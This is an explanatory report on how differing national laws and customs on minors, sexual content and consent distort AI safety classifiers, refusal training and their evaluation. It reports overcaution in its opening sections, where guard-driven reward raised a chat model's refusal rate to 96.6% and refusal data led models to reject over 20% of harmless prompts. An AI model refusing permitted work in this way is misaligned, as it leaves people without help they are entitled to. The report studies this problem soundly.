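# How Differing Legal and Cultural Definitions of Sexual Harm Distort AI Safety Classifiers

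## Harm taxonomies and the classifiers built on them

Companies that run chatbots, image generators and social networks use automated filters to catch material they do not allow. These filters rely on a harm taxonomy, a set of categories of prohibited or risky content, each with a definition. A safety classifier, or guard model, determines whether a text or image falls into one of these categories. Developers of chat models also use refusal data, examples that teach or test when a model should decline a request. Companies often use the same classifiers and refusal data in many countries, which define sexual content, minors and consent differently. A classifier whose categories match one country's law can therefore block material that is lawful in another, or allow material that is unlawful there.

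Taxonomies differ in size and precision. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and usage policies. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has four categories, Meta's Llama Guard 3 has fourteen, and KORA, a child-safety benchmark, has 26. For 30 of the 174 categories, the published definition has too little detail to tell whether it describes the model's output, the user's intent or the user's situation.

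### Where the classifier sits

In a chat service, an input filter checks the user's message before the chat model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. One classifier can do both jobs. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model built at Meta that switches between the two when the developer changes the wording of its instructions. The researchers kept the tasks separate because users mostly ask for information and chat models mostly give it, so an acceptable question can still receive an unacceptable answer. Social platforms run similar filters on what their users post. Some commercial services, including Azure's (*TWGuard*, 2026), check both user-generated and AI-generated content.

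A classifier can also shape the chat model itself by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries out answers and receives a numerical score for each. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on a small chat model. When the reward depended only on the guard model's output, the chat model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Most of those refusals were desirable, but if the rate covers the whole test, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. When the training signal also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and a separate classifier still rated 98.1% of the answers safe.

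Refusal data work more directly. Each training example pairs a prompt that the model should decline with a suitable refusal, and developers mix these pairs into ordinary training material. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 1,000 such pairs to 20,000 ordinary examples and trained three models on the mixture. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Declining a request that the applicable rules permit is called over-refusal. Lu and colleagues attribute it to the way training on one refusal raises the probability of refusing another prompt, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts act on the model's parameters.

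A classifier's position in the system affects how easily it can be adapted to national differences. An operator can, in principle, set an input or output filter differently for each country, whereas refusal behavior learned in training carries over to every country where the model is used.

### From a law to a test score

There are several steps of translation between a statute and a classifier's output. Different people carry out these steps, and a country's assumptions can enter at any step without anyone writing them down.

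A company first turns the laws and customs of its markets into a policy, its written rules on which content it prohibits. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Even a long policy may not account for local differences. A practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that intimate imagery means one thing in Saudi Arabia and another in Finland, but that moderators cannot have policies specific to a country or culture. Whoever writes a single global policy therefore has to choose whose definition to use.

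The policy is then condensed into category definitions that an annotator or a model can apply. Inan and colleagues distinguish the taxonomy, which lists the classes, from the guidelines, which set the line between allowed and disallowed content within each class. Two companies can share a category called "sexual content" and still draw that line in different places. The word "illegal" can also tie a definition to one country's law. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation system, whose taxonomy had a separate level for sexual content depicting acts that could be illegal in real life. According to a footnote, "illegal" mapped most closely to United States law. This choice probably changed few of the system's verdicts, since lawful erotic content also counted as undesired. But a service that allowed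 erotica and blocked only the "illegal" level would be applying American law to all its users.

Annotators then label each item in the training and test data with a verdict or category. Markov and colleagues warn that when the instructions are imprecise, annotators from different social and cultural backgrounds rely on their own judgement. The number of annotators and items can be small. Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for weaknesses, labelled the 13,997 prompts behind the first Llama Guard, and only 283 fell under sexual content. Annotators also disagree because they make mistakes, the policy is ambiguous or their values differ. Developers usually resolve these disagreements by majority vote. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that this treats all three causes alike.

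Translating taxonomies or training labels can also distort a classifier. *IndicGuard* (2026) criticises the common practice of machine-translating English taxonomies because the practice assumes that categories of harm are the same in every culture. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) aimed to account for culture in *FanarGuard*, a filter for Arabic and English, but they still scored each training example in one language and copied the score to its translation.

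A classifier trained on the labels gives each new item a score. In Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the score is the probability that the model's answer begins with "unsafe", and a threshold converts it into a verdict. An item that scores 0.6 counts as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7. Moving the threshold makes the classifier stricter or more lenient for all items, so it cannot, on its own, separate two items with the same score when one country permits only the first and its neighbour only the second.

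Finally, developers run the classifier on a test set and compare its outputs with the set's labels. Those labels come from the same chain, so a good score means agreement with a particular policy. Meta cautions that guard models are difficult to compare because each does better on test data labeled under a policy similar to its own.

### False positives, precision and recall

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images and country A prohibits 100 of them. A classifier flags 120 images, of which 90 are prohibited. The other 30 are permitted, so they are false positives. The 10 prohibited images it missed are false negatives.

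Precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited, here 90/120, or 0.75. Recall is the share of prohibited items that the classifier flagged, here 90/100, or 0.90. F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.82.

If country B permits 30 of the 90 images that the classifier flagged correctly under A's law, those 30 are disputed items, which one jurisdiction prohibits and another permits. The classifier and its verdicts stay the same.

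| | Labels of country A | Labels of country B |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited images | 100 | 70 |
| Prohibited and flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False positives | 30 | 60 |
| False negatives | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

More training on country A's labels would not help, though an engineer who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the classifier needed more training.

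Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a classifier because prohibited content is usually rare. In a study by Majumdar and colleagues, human annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe, so a filter that flagged nothing would have been 97.3% accurate. Bluesky's deployed moderation system had a precision of 1.00 on these posts, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. Everything it flagged was unsafe under the annotators' reading of the policy, but it missed most of the posts they judged unsafe. The recall figure is rough because the sample had only 27 unsafe posts, though the gap between precision and recall is too large to be due to chance.

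### Illegal, against the rules, or unacceptable

Content can be called "prohibited" on different grounds. It is illegal where a country's law forbids it. It is against a service's rules where the company's terms exclude it, whatever the law says. It is culturally unacceptable where many people in a place consider it wrong, even if neither the law nor the company's terms forbid it. These grounds often overlap, which is one reason people confuse them.

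Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes separate checks for company rules and local law. When a government reports a post, staff first check it against Meta's Community Standards and remove it everywhere if it breaks them. If it doesn't, lawyers assess whether it breaks local law, and after a human-rights review Meta may block it in that country alone. By default, Meta does not enforce local law automatically at scale, although some countries' laws occasionally require it to. Its automated moderation of ordinary posts therefore applies mainly the global rules.

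Public records have the same tilt. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a database and state whether the ground was illegality or a breach of terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of these reports name the provider's own terms. This doesn't mean that nearly all the content was lawful, because providers can also cite their terms against illegal content, and terms are easier to invoke than statutes that vary between member states. Either way, the database contains little information about what is illegal in which country.

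Custom is even harder to isolate. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, note that in Thailand insulting the royal family has legal consequences, while criticising it is lawful but some consider it inappropriate. Their annotators nonetheless judged whether a text was appropriate in terms of both "tradition and regulation" in a single verdict. Items without a clear majority received the label "sensitive", which shows that annotators disagreed but not why. Fatehkia and colleagues scored harmlessness and cultural fit separately, though neither score measures legality. An answer recommending frog meat can therefore pass as safe and still conflict with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies.

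Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy their models received, but did not include national law. Most experiments on differing definitions also use company rules, so their results are only indirect evidence about statutes.

### Five example items

Five items make the disagreements concrete:

- an explicit photograph of a 19-year-old who looks younger;
- a drawing of an invented minor that is unlawful only where the law covers drawings;
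- a sexual-health leaflet for 15-year-olds;
- a generated nude image of an identifiable adult, made without that person's agreement;
- a classical painting of a nude.

The correct label for the photograph may depend on the person's actual age, which the picture doesn't show. A classifier can estimate apparent age, or how old the person looks, but the actual age has to come from another source. The generated image belongs to the class of non-consensual intimate images, which are real or generated sexual images of an identifiable person that someone made or shared without that person's agreement. Whether the person agreed isn't visible in the image either. Age and agreement can accompany an item as attributes, meaning recorded information that is not itself a verdict. For the drawing, however, a classifier may recognise the content perfectly and still have no single correct answer, because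 countries differ on whether such a drawing is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The leaflet tests whether a system can tell education from erotica. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy did not class sex-education material as undesired, so flagging the leaflet would have been an error by the company's own standard. A chat model that declined to help a school nurse write it would be over-refusing, as long as the applicable rules allow the leaflet for readers of that age.

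In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three publicly available nudity classifiers, all now old, on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. The classifiers flagged 7.4%, 8.0% and 35.8% of them. The classifier with the lowest figure also flagged only 72.2% of a set of pornographic images, compared with about 95% for the other two, so its low figure does not show that it was better at recognizing art. Riccio and colleagues count every flagged artwork as a false positive because they treat all artistic nudity as safe. Under a policy that prohibits every nude, the same flags would be correct, and the classifier that flagged 35.8% would have the best recall of the three on that collection.

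## How laws differ on minors

Every country that prohibits CSAM has to decide whom the prohibition protects and which material it covers. Legislators set an age limit and decide whether it refers only to a person's actual age or also to apparent age. They also decide whether the minor has to be a real person, so countries with the same age limit can treat drawings differently. Finally, they choose which media the law covers, which may include text and sound as well as pictures, and whether the material has to show a sexual act or a sexualised pose is enough.

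Criminal statutes prohibit acts, such as making, sharing or possessing an item, whereas a classifier labels the item itself. Kuo and Raidma (2024), in *Global CSAM Legislative Overview Executive Summary*, compared the laws of 61 countries for INHOPE, the international network of hotlines that take public reports of CSAM. They found that Sweden prohibits distributing a highly realistic drawing but not making one and keeping it for personal use. A single label for the drawing cannot record that one act is illegal and the other is not.

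The European Union's *Directive 2011/93/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) sets a common minimum for member states. It defines a child as anyone under 18. Its definitions also cover anyone "appearing to be a child" and "realistic images", which need not involve a real child. The wording concerns visual material, so each member state decides how to treat text and audio. Article 5 also lets states exempt material in which the person who looked like a child was in fact 18 or older.

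### The age of consent and the age limit for images

The directive leaves the age of consent to national law, and many countries set it below the age limit for images. The main statutes of four countries show how far apart the two ages can be.

| Country | Age of consent | Age limit for sexual images | Treatment of invented minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 14 | 18, with separate offences for ages under 14 and 14 to 17 | Distribution is an offence; possession depends on realism and age group |
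| United Kingdom | 16 | 18 | Photograph-like images count as photographs; a separate offence covers most others |
| United States | 16 to 18, by state | 18 under federal law | Mainly obscenity law |
| Japan | 16, with an exception for partners close in age | 18 | Largely outside the child-pornography statute |

The age of consent and the age limit for sexual images address different harms. An age of consent concerns an encounter between particular people, while a picture of that encounter can circulate for decades among people the teenager never agreed to involve. The British Parliament raised the limit for images from 16 to 18 in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 and left the age of consent at 16. A 17-year-old in Britain can therefore lawfully have sex, but a partner who photographs it commits an offence unless the two are married, in a civil partnership or living together as a couple.

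Germany's Criminal Code has separate image offences for two age groups of minors. Section 184b covers children under 14, and section 184c covers youths aged 14 to 17, with lower penalties. Both sections prohibit distributing fictional material. Possession is an offence under section 184b only if the content shows an actual or realistic event, and under section 184c only if it shows an actual one. A German annotator using a taxonomy with one category for everybody under 18 could not record which offence applied.

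British law treats images that look like photographs differently from other images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children. Pseudo-photographs are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made, so the act also applies to indecent photorealistic images of children from an image generator. For drawings and other images, section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 created a narrower possession offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, which applies only if the image is pornographic and grossly offensive and has certain sexual content.

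Japan's 1999 child-pornography statute protects people under 18 and generally covers only depictions of real children. Kuo and Raidma report a 2020 ruling that computer graphics depicting real naked children counted as child pornography. Generated images of invented children can still be unlawful as obscene material if they show genitals explicitly. A classifier with only the labels "CSAM" and "not CSAM" would miss this second ground for illegality.

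A developer can easily set the age limit too low or too high. If the developer uses the age of consent as the limit for images, the classifier will allow unlawful pictures of 16- and 17-year-olds. If the developer applies the limit of 18 to every sexual subject, the classifier may flag a sexual-health leaflet for 15-year-olds, although none of the image offences covers education.

### Drawings, generated images and text

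Kuo and Raidma sorted each country's law into one of four categories for each kind of material. The bracketed figures below are for countries they marked as prohibiting the material only under certain conditions.

| Material | Illegal | Not illegal | Depends on context | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, manga and artistic interpretations | 44 (9) | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Digitally generated material | 40 (5) | 7 | 4 | 10 |
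| Realistic images of a minor | 55 (3) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adults who appear to be minors | 27 (9) | 23 | 2 | 9 |
| Text | 27 (9) | 21 | 4 | 9 |
| Fictional text | 24 (10) | 22 | 5 | 10 |

Agreement is widest on realistic images. It is much weaker on fictional text, which 24 of the 51 countries with an answer prohibit.

The "illegal" column also hides differences between countries. Austria and the Netherlands are both among the 44 that prohibit drawings, but Austria permits a drawing that is obviously unreal, and the Netherlands prohibits only a realistic representation of a child. An annotator who labelled a plainly stylised drawing "illegal" in both countries would be wrong about both. Italy, in the opposite column, generally permits drawings, but one based on a photograph of actual abuse can be illegal there.

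Laws also differ within the European Union. By Kuo and Raidma's classification, 21 of the 27 member states prohibit drawings in some form, while Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Romania and Slovakia generally do not. Both groups can comply with the directive because it covers only "realistic images".

Photorealistic AI-generated images fall under two rows of the table, digitally generated material and realistic images, and the rows can conflict. Kuo and Raidma list Denmark, Finland and Moldova as permitting digitally generated material but prohibiting realistic images. They explain that Finland allows material that is distinctly digital, so the test there is apparently whether a viewer could mistake the image for a photograph. They give no such explanation for Denmark or Moldova. Someone building a training set from only the row on digital material could label photorealistic images as permitted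 in Finland when the law prohibits them.

The countries are almost evenly divided on whether to prohibit sexual text about minors, which matters for chat models because they produce mostly text. Kuo and Raidma list Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that do not prohibit it. Portugal prohibits it only in a conversation with a minor, so a passage that is lawful in a novel can be criminal in a private message to a minor. Thailand prohibits textual depictions but not fictional ones, although its hotline may regard the fictional ones as harmful. Cambodia exempts text written for medical reasons. A filter that has only the passage, and not its recipient or purpose, lacks information needed to apply some of these laws.

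Laws also differ on sound. Thirty of 45 countries prohibit audio recordings of abuse, and 27 of 45 prohibit spoken retellings. Spanish law requires a visual representation, though investigators may use a soundtrack to judge whether a video is pornographic.

### When the picture does not show the age

Sexually explicit material that shows a minor who looks like an adult is the only category that Kuo and Raidma count as prohibited in all 61 countries, but practice differs. The Polish hotline acts only if reliable information confirms the person's age. Danish hotline staff treat the material as CSAM if they judge that the person is very likely a minor. In Argentina, the prohibition may not cover an image if the person appears to be an adult.

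In Sweden, anyone who produces such material is liable if the person shown is under 18, however mature they look. Anyone who distributes, sells or possesses it is liable only if the image and its context make it evident that the person is under 18. The photographer can therefore be liable when a later recipient of the same file is not.

The photograph of the 19-year-old who looks younger poses the reverse problem. Of the European Union's 27 members, Kuo and Raidma list 14 as prohibiting explicit material with adults who appear to be minors and 12 as not prohibiting it, with no information for Cyprus. The option in Article 5 allows this split. Spain is among the 14, but its definition exempts a person who was 18 or older when the image was made, so proof of age would exempt the photograph there.

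When there is no proof of a person's age, an image's classification depends on how each country treats the uncertainty. The French hotline treats such an image as CSAM if there is no evidence that the person is over 18, or if viewers could easily take the person for a minor. Austria, Colombia and Mexico also prohibit images of people whose age is unclear if there are signs that they could be under 18. A photograph of unknown origin could therefore remain online in Poland but count as CSAM in France, and a more accurate estimate of apparent age would not resolve this difference.

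### Poses, captions and medical images

Legislators also disagree about material that shows no sexual act. Sexualised modelling or posing by minors is illegal in 29 countries, not illegal in 16, and dependent on context in six; there is no information for another ten. Japanese law requires that the image exhibit or emphasise sexual body parts and arouse the viewer. In the Czech Republic, the producer's intent can be decisive. French courts and police look for a focus on the genitals or nudity, an explicit position, or clothing and objects unsuited to the child's age. These criteria in principle exclude ordinary naturist pictures.

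Whether an image is legal can depend on its context. Twenty-one countries prohibit a non-explicit picture of a child if it carries a sexual caption or comment, and 22 do not. In the Netherlands, it depends on whether the words are part of the image. Fifteen countries prohibit non-explicit pictures that belong to a series containing CSAM, and 28 do not, although hotlines in six of those 28 still treat the pictures as illegal. A classifier that receives one image at a time does not have the rest of the series and often does not have the comments.

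Whether a medical image is legal also depends on how it is used. Kuo and Raidma list only Armenia, the Philippines and Portugal as prohibiting such images, and 42 countries as permitting them. Colombia, Denmark, Estonia and Türkiye stop permitting an image when someone takes it out of its medical setting and puts it online. A "medical context" attribute is therefore useful only if it describes both why the image was made and where it is now.

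### Images that teenagers make of themselves

Teenagers sometimes take sexual pictures of themselves and send them to each other. In many countries these pictures are CSAM even when both teenagers are above the age of consent, because the usual age limit for CSAM is 18. Kuo and Raidma found that 51 countries prohibit such material, 17 of them with conditions.

Some countries exempt teenagers who make sexual pictures of themselves, but the pictures mostly remain illegal for other people to have. In Denmark, children do not commit an offence by making or distributing pictures of themselves, and people above 15 may share their own pictures with a boyfriend or girlfriend. Anyone else who obtains, possesses or distributes them is handling CSAM. Croatia does not punish children for making and possessing pictures of themselves and each other by mutual consent for personal use. Estonia goes further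 and allows consensual sharing between people under 18, as long as it is private, unpaid and part of sexual activity that is not itself a crime. Hungary and Ukraine permit minors to make such material but not to share it.

German law has a comparable exception for youths. Section 184c exempts people who make such images solely for their own use and with the consent of those shown. Kuo and Raidma note that the Lanzarote Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty against child sexual abuse, is likewise not intended to govern consensual sexual activity between minors.

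The image alone does not show whether any of these exceptions applies. A platform that finds such a picture in a Danish teenager's message would have to know who took it, who received it and whether both agreed. If it labels the picture CSAM without those facts, it may report a teenager for conduct that Danish law permits. A "permitted" label becomes wrong as soon as a stranger obtains a copy.

### Definitions of grooming

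Grooming, the solicitation of a child for sexual purposes, takes place through conversation, so chat services need a definition of it too. The European Union's 2011 directive defines the online offence narrowly. It applies only when an adult uses information and communication technology to propose meeting a child below the age of consent in order to commit certain sexual offences, and when there are also "material acts leading to such a meeting". Those acts, such as buying a train ticket, may leave no trace in the conversation.

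A joint statement by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2011) describes offline grooming as the intentional manipulation of a child under the age of consent, which varies between countries. In Austria, grooming is illegal if the child is under 14. The United Kingdom's offences of sexual communication with a child and of meeting a child after grooming apply if the child is under 16. The same message to a 15-year-old could therefore be an offence in the United Kingdom but fall outside Austria's grooming law.

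Kuo and Raidma count 55 countries that prohibit soliciting minors for an offline meeting and 55 that prohibit soliciting them for online sexual activity, though the two groups are not identical. Thailand does not prohibit solicitation for a meeting and prohibits online solicitation only when CSAM production is involved. Colombia has no separate solicitation offence and relies on other crimes. Japan prohibits asking a child under 16 to meet for obscene purposes, but if the child is 13 to 15, the person asking must be at least five years older. A grooming classifier for Japan would need both people's ages, which a chat log may not contain.

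### Limits of the survey and the American entry

Hotlines supplied the survey's information for INHOPE's member countries, while Kuo and Raidma used public information for 12 other parties to the Lanzarote Convention. Hotline staff know how their authorities handle reports, but their answers sometimes mix practice with law. Canada, China and India are absent, and 47 of the 61 countries are in Europe, so the totals should not be taken as representative of the world.

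The survey's coding also appears uneven. It lists the United Kingdom as prohibiting sexualised modelling or posing by minors but not sexualised images of them, although the two categories overlap. It counts 55 countries that prohibit soliciting a child for online sexual activity but names only 53, and the Netherlands and South Korea appear under none of the four answers. The list for minors who look like adults has 63 names because it includes Brazil and New Zealand, which are not in the survey. These mistakes are too small to change the broad pattern, but a developer who copied individual entries into a classifier would copy them too.

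The American entry needs the most correction. It dates from 2020, lists drawings and realistic images as "not illegal", subject to context, and gives no information on digitally generated material. The background is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court had allowed states to ban child pornography largely because producing it harms children, and in *Ashcroft* it held that this reasoning did not extend to images made without a child.

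Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. Federal law now defines child pornography to include computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A defendant can generally defend against the charge by proving that no actual minor was involved, but not if the image was altered to show an identifiable minor. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code separately covers obscene depictions of minors, expressly including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor does not exist.

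"Not illegal" is thus a fair description of some drawings in the United States, but not of many realistic images. To decide whether a work is obscene, American courts generally use the test from *Miller v. California* (1973). They ask whether the work appeals to a prurient interest, whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Because they judge the first two partly by local community standards, a drawing may have no single correct label even within the United States. Text can also be obscene, so the "not illegal" entry for text is incomplete too.

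The entry on grooming is more misleading. Kuo and Raidma list solicitation in the United States as not illegal but dependent on context. Federal law has no offence called "grooming", but section 2422(b) of the criminal code prohibits using the internet to persuade or entice a person under 18 into unlawful sexual activity. A developer who relied on the entry would treat a good deal of conduct as permitted even though federal prosecutors can bring charges for it.

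### Changes in 2025 and 2026

AI-generated material has led legislators to revise their definitions. In the European Union, governments and Parliament have been negotiating a replacement for the 2011 directive. The Council of the EU approved the governments' position in December 2024 (*The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). An explanatory passage states that adding "reproductions and representations" could ensure that the definition covers deepfakes and future techniques. A Council draft places those words beside "realistic images", a term already in the 2011 law.

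Euronews (2025) reported that the governments' position stopped short of criminalising AI-generated abuse material. That describes the definition too sweepingly, because the explanatory passage expressly refers to AI-made images. The European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children and child sexual abuse material* summarises the amendments that members adopted in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, which were more explicit than the governments' text. Parliament wanted the definition to name AI and deepfake technologies and to apply however an image was created or manipulated. It also sought an exemption for consensual sexual activity between peers of similar age and maturity.

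In the same negotiations, seven countries, including Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, warned that children above the age of consent remain especially vulnerable, according to Euronews. The governments' text accordingly said that a child who has reached that age must still agree voluntarily, and that courts cannot infer agreement solely from a lack of physical resistance.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the directive on 22 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) lists grooming and the production, possession or dissemination of instruction manuals for abuse among the new offences. Criminalising manuals will be a substantial change, because Kuo and Raidma had classed them as not illegal in seven member states (conditionally in Ireland). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), the British hotline, says the directive will also criminalise designing,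 adapting, distributing and supplying AI systems for making abuse material, and welcomes this as closing gaps between member states.

The age of consent will still differ between EU countries. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that member states keep control over it and have three years to bring the directive into national law. The EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* shows that the deal had not yet been formally adopted when Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee was preparing to endorse it. Even where the directive brings definitions closer together, classifiers will face different national rules for some years.

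The British government took a similar approach to AI tools in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM. It also extended the existing offence on abuse manuals to cover guidance on creating such images. The images themselves needed less new law because the definition of pseudo-photographs already covered photorealistic ones.

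In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images of identifiable people, including AI forgeries, with separate provisions for minors. The Act does not cover wholly invented children, so obscenity law remains important for images of them. In February 2025, in *United States v. Anderegg*, an obscenity prosecution over AI-generated images, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images at home but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects private possession of obscene material. Under this reasoning, a person can lawfully keep a generated image at home but commit a crime by sending it to someone else. The government appealed.

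## How laws and customs differ on adult sexual content and consent

Sexual images of real minors are illegal almost everywhere, but countries disagree about adult content, and some do not regard it as harmful in itself. Distributing an explicit video of two consenting adults is a crime in Indonesia. A German website may show the same video if it keeps minors out, and a Japanese publisher can usually sell it after blurring the genitals.

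### Bans, age limits and obscenity tests

Indonesia's Pornography Act of 2008 has one of the broadest definitions of pornography. It covers pictures, sketches, cartoons, writing, sound, conversations and body movements that contain obscenity or sexual exploitation and violate society's norms of decency. Article 4 lists the kinds of explicit content it covers, including intercourse, masturbation, nudity and genitals. Article 8 makes it an offence for performers to consent to being pornographic models. Indonesia has charged local and foreign creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, under the act (Fortune, 2026).

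Article 242 of Russia's Criminal Code prohibits the "illegal" distribution, public display and advertising of pornography. No statute sets out a legal way to do these things, although the word "illegal" implies that one exists, so the article works much like a ban on distribution. Keeping adult pornography for private use is not an offence. South Korea also prohibits distributing obscene material online.

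In Germany, legality depends mainly on who receives the material. Section 184 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to give pornography to anyone under 18 or to send it to people who have not asked for it. Adults may otherwise buy and watch it, although section 184a prohibits distributing pornography that shows violence or sexual acts with animals. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 likewise requires services to use effective age checks to keep children from pornography. In September the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a binding information request. Later that month it began investigating Pornhub's age checks. In the United States, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

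A classifier's "pornographic" label is enough for a service to decide to block an item in Indonesia, but in Germany or Britain the service must also find out the user's age.

Japan and India rely on obscenity tests, which leave more to the courts. Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code prohibits distributing or publicly displaying obscene material without defining "obscene". In a 1957 case about a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the Supreme Court defined obscene material as material that needlessly excites sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and violates good sexual morals. Japanese producers blur genitals to avoid violating Article 175, a convention that the article doesn't mention.

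India's Information Technology Act 2000 has two overlapping offences. Section 67 covers publishing or transmitting electronic material that is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest or tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience. Section 67A covers material containing a sexually explicit act and carries a higher maximum penalty. Watching such material in private is not an offence under either section. In *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014), the Supreme Court held that judges should apply contemporary community standards when deciding what is obscene.

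Indonesia's norms of decency, Japan's sense of shame and India's community standards all bring custom into the law by referring judges to what people in the country find acceptable. These views change over time without any amendment to the statute, so even a correct label can go out of date. An annotator from another country can read section 67 and still not know how an Indian court would apply it.

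### Nudity, education and LGBT subjects

Nudity alone is usually not pornography in Germany. Courts there look for a crude, obtrusive focus on sexual acts that leaves out other human aspects. Indonesia's 2008 pornography act explicitly covers nudity and includes sketches, so its wording could cover a classical painting of a nude. The new Criminal Code, in force since January 2026, makes that less likely because it has its own pornography offence and exempts works of art, culture, sport, health and science.

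Two court cases show how much context can matter in judging obscenity. The photograph in *Aveek Sarkar* showed the tennis player Boris Becker and his fiancée nude, and the Indian court found it not obscene, partly because the accompanying article opposed racism. In Japan, prosecutors charged the artist Megumi Igarashi over works based on her own genitals. The courts acquitted her of displaying decorated plaster casts but convicted her of distributing data for a 3D printer, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2020. A classifier trained to detect genitals would give the casts and the data the same label because both reproduced the same body part.

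Sexual education is often exempt too, but the exemptions vary in strength. India's act exempts a publication if the publisher proves that it is for the public good in the interest of science, literature, art or learning. This exemption is weaker than a rule that excludes sexual-health information from the offence. Indonesia's act leaves the conditions for using pornographic material in education and health services to a government regulation.

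Russia restricts some information about sexuality even when it is not explicit. Article 6.21 of the Code of Administrative Offences prohibits "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations, which includes presenting them as attractive or as socially equal to traditional ones. The rule originally protected minors, and in December 2022 Parliament extended it to audiences of all ages. In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court also declared an "international LGBT movement" extremist. A sexual-health leaflet that treats gay and straight couples alike could therefore be illegal in Russia even if it contains nothing a sexual-content classifier would detect.

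Indonesia's pornography law distinguishes between kinds of sexual content. The official explanation of Article 4 lists lesbian and homosexual sex, along with oral and anal sex, as examples of "deviant" intercourse. The distinction makes little practical difference for an explicit video, which would be illegal anyway. But if a developer used the list to decide which subjects are sexual, a classifier might treat any mention of a same-sex couple as a warning sign.

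A company also has to consider whether it should enforce a given national rule. In *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that the earlier version of the propaganda law violated freedom of expression and discriminated against gay people. A classifier that accurately applied Russia's Article 6.21 would enforce the kind of restriction that the court ruled against.

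### Consent to a sexual act

Criminal laws define rape in two main ways. Under a force-based definition, prosecutors must prove violence, a threat or the exploitation of a person's helplessness. Under a consent-based definition, they need only prove that the person did not agree.

Russia and South Korea base their definitions of rape on force. Article 131 of Russia's Criminal Code refers to violence, threats of violence and the victim's helpless state, while Article 297 of South Korea's Criminal Act refers to violence or intimidation. Sweden has based its definition on consent since 2018, so intercourse with someone who is not taking part voluntarily is rape. Under English law, a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice.

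Some laws fall between these models. Since 2016 Germany has prohibited sexual acts against a person's "recognisable will", so the refusal must generally have been recognisable to the other person. In 2023 Japan replaced its force-based offence with one that lists eight kinds of circumstance, including alcohol, sleep, shock and abuse of social position, that can make it hard for a person to form, express or carry out a refusal.

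Suppose a woman freezes and says nothing while an acquaintance has sex with her, without violence or threats. In Sweden, this can be rape because she did not take part voluntarily. In Germany, much depends on whether her unwillingness was recognisable or whether the man exploited her inability to express it. In Japan, prosecutors would try to show that fear or shock made refusal difficult. In South Korea, prosecutors would have difficulty proving rape.

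The European Commission proposed a common, consent-based definition of rape for EU member states in what became Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, but the definition was left out after governments including those of France and Germany opposed it. France changed its own law in November 2025, and its definition of rape now refers to consent that is free, informed, specific, given beforehand and revocable.

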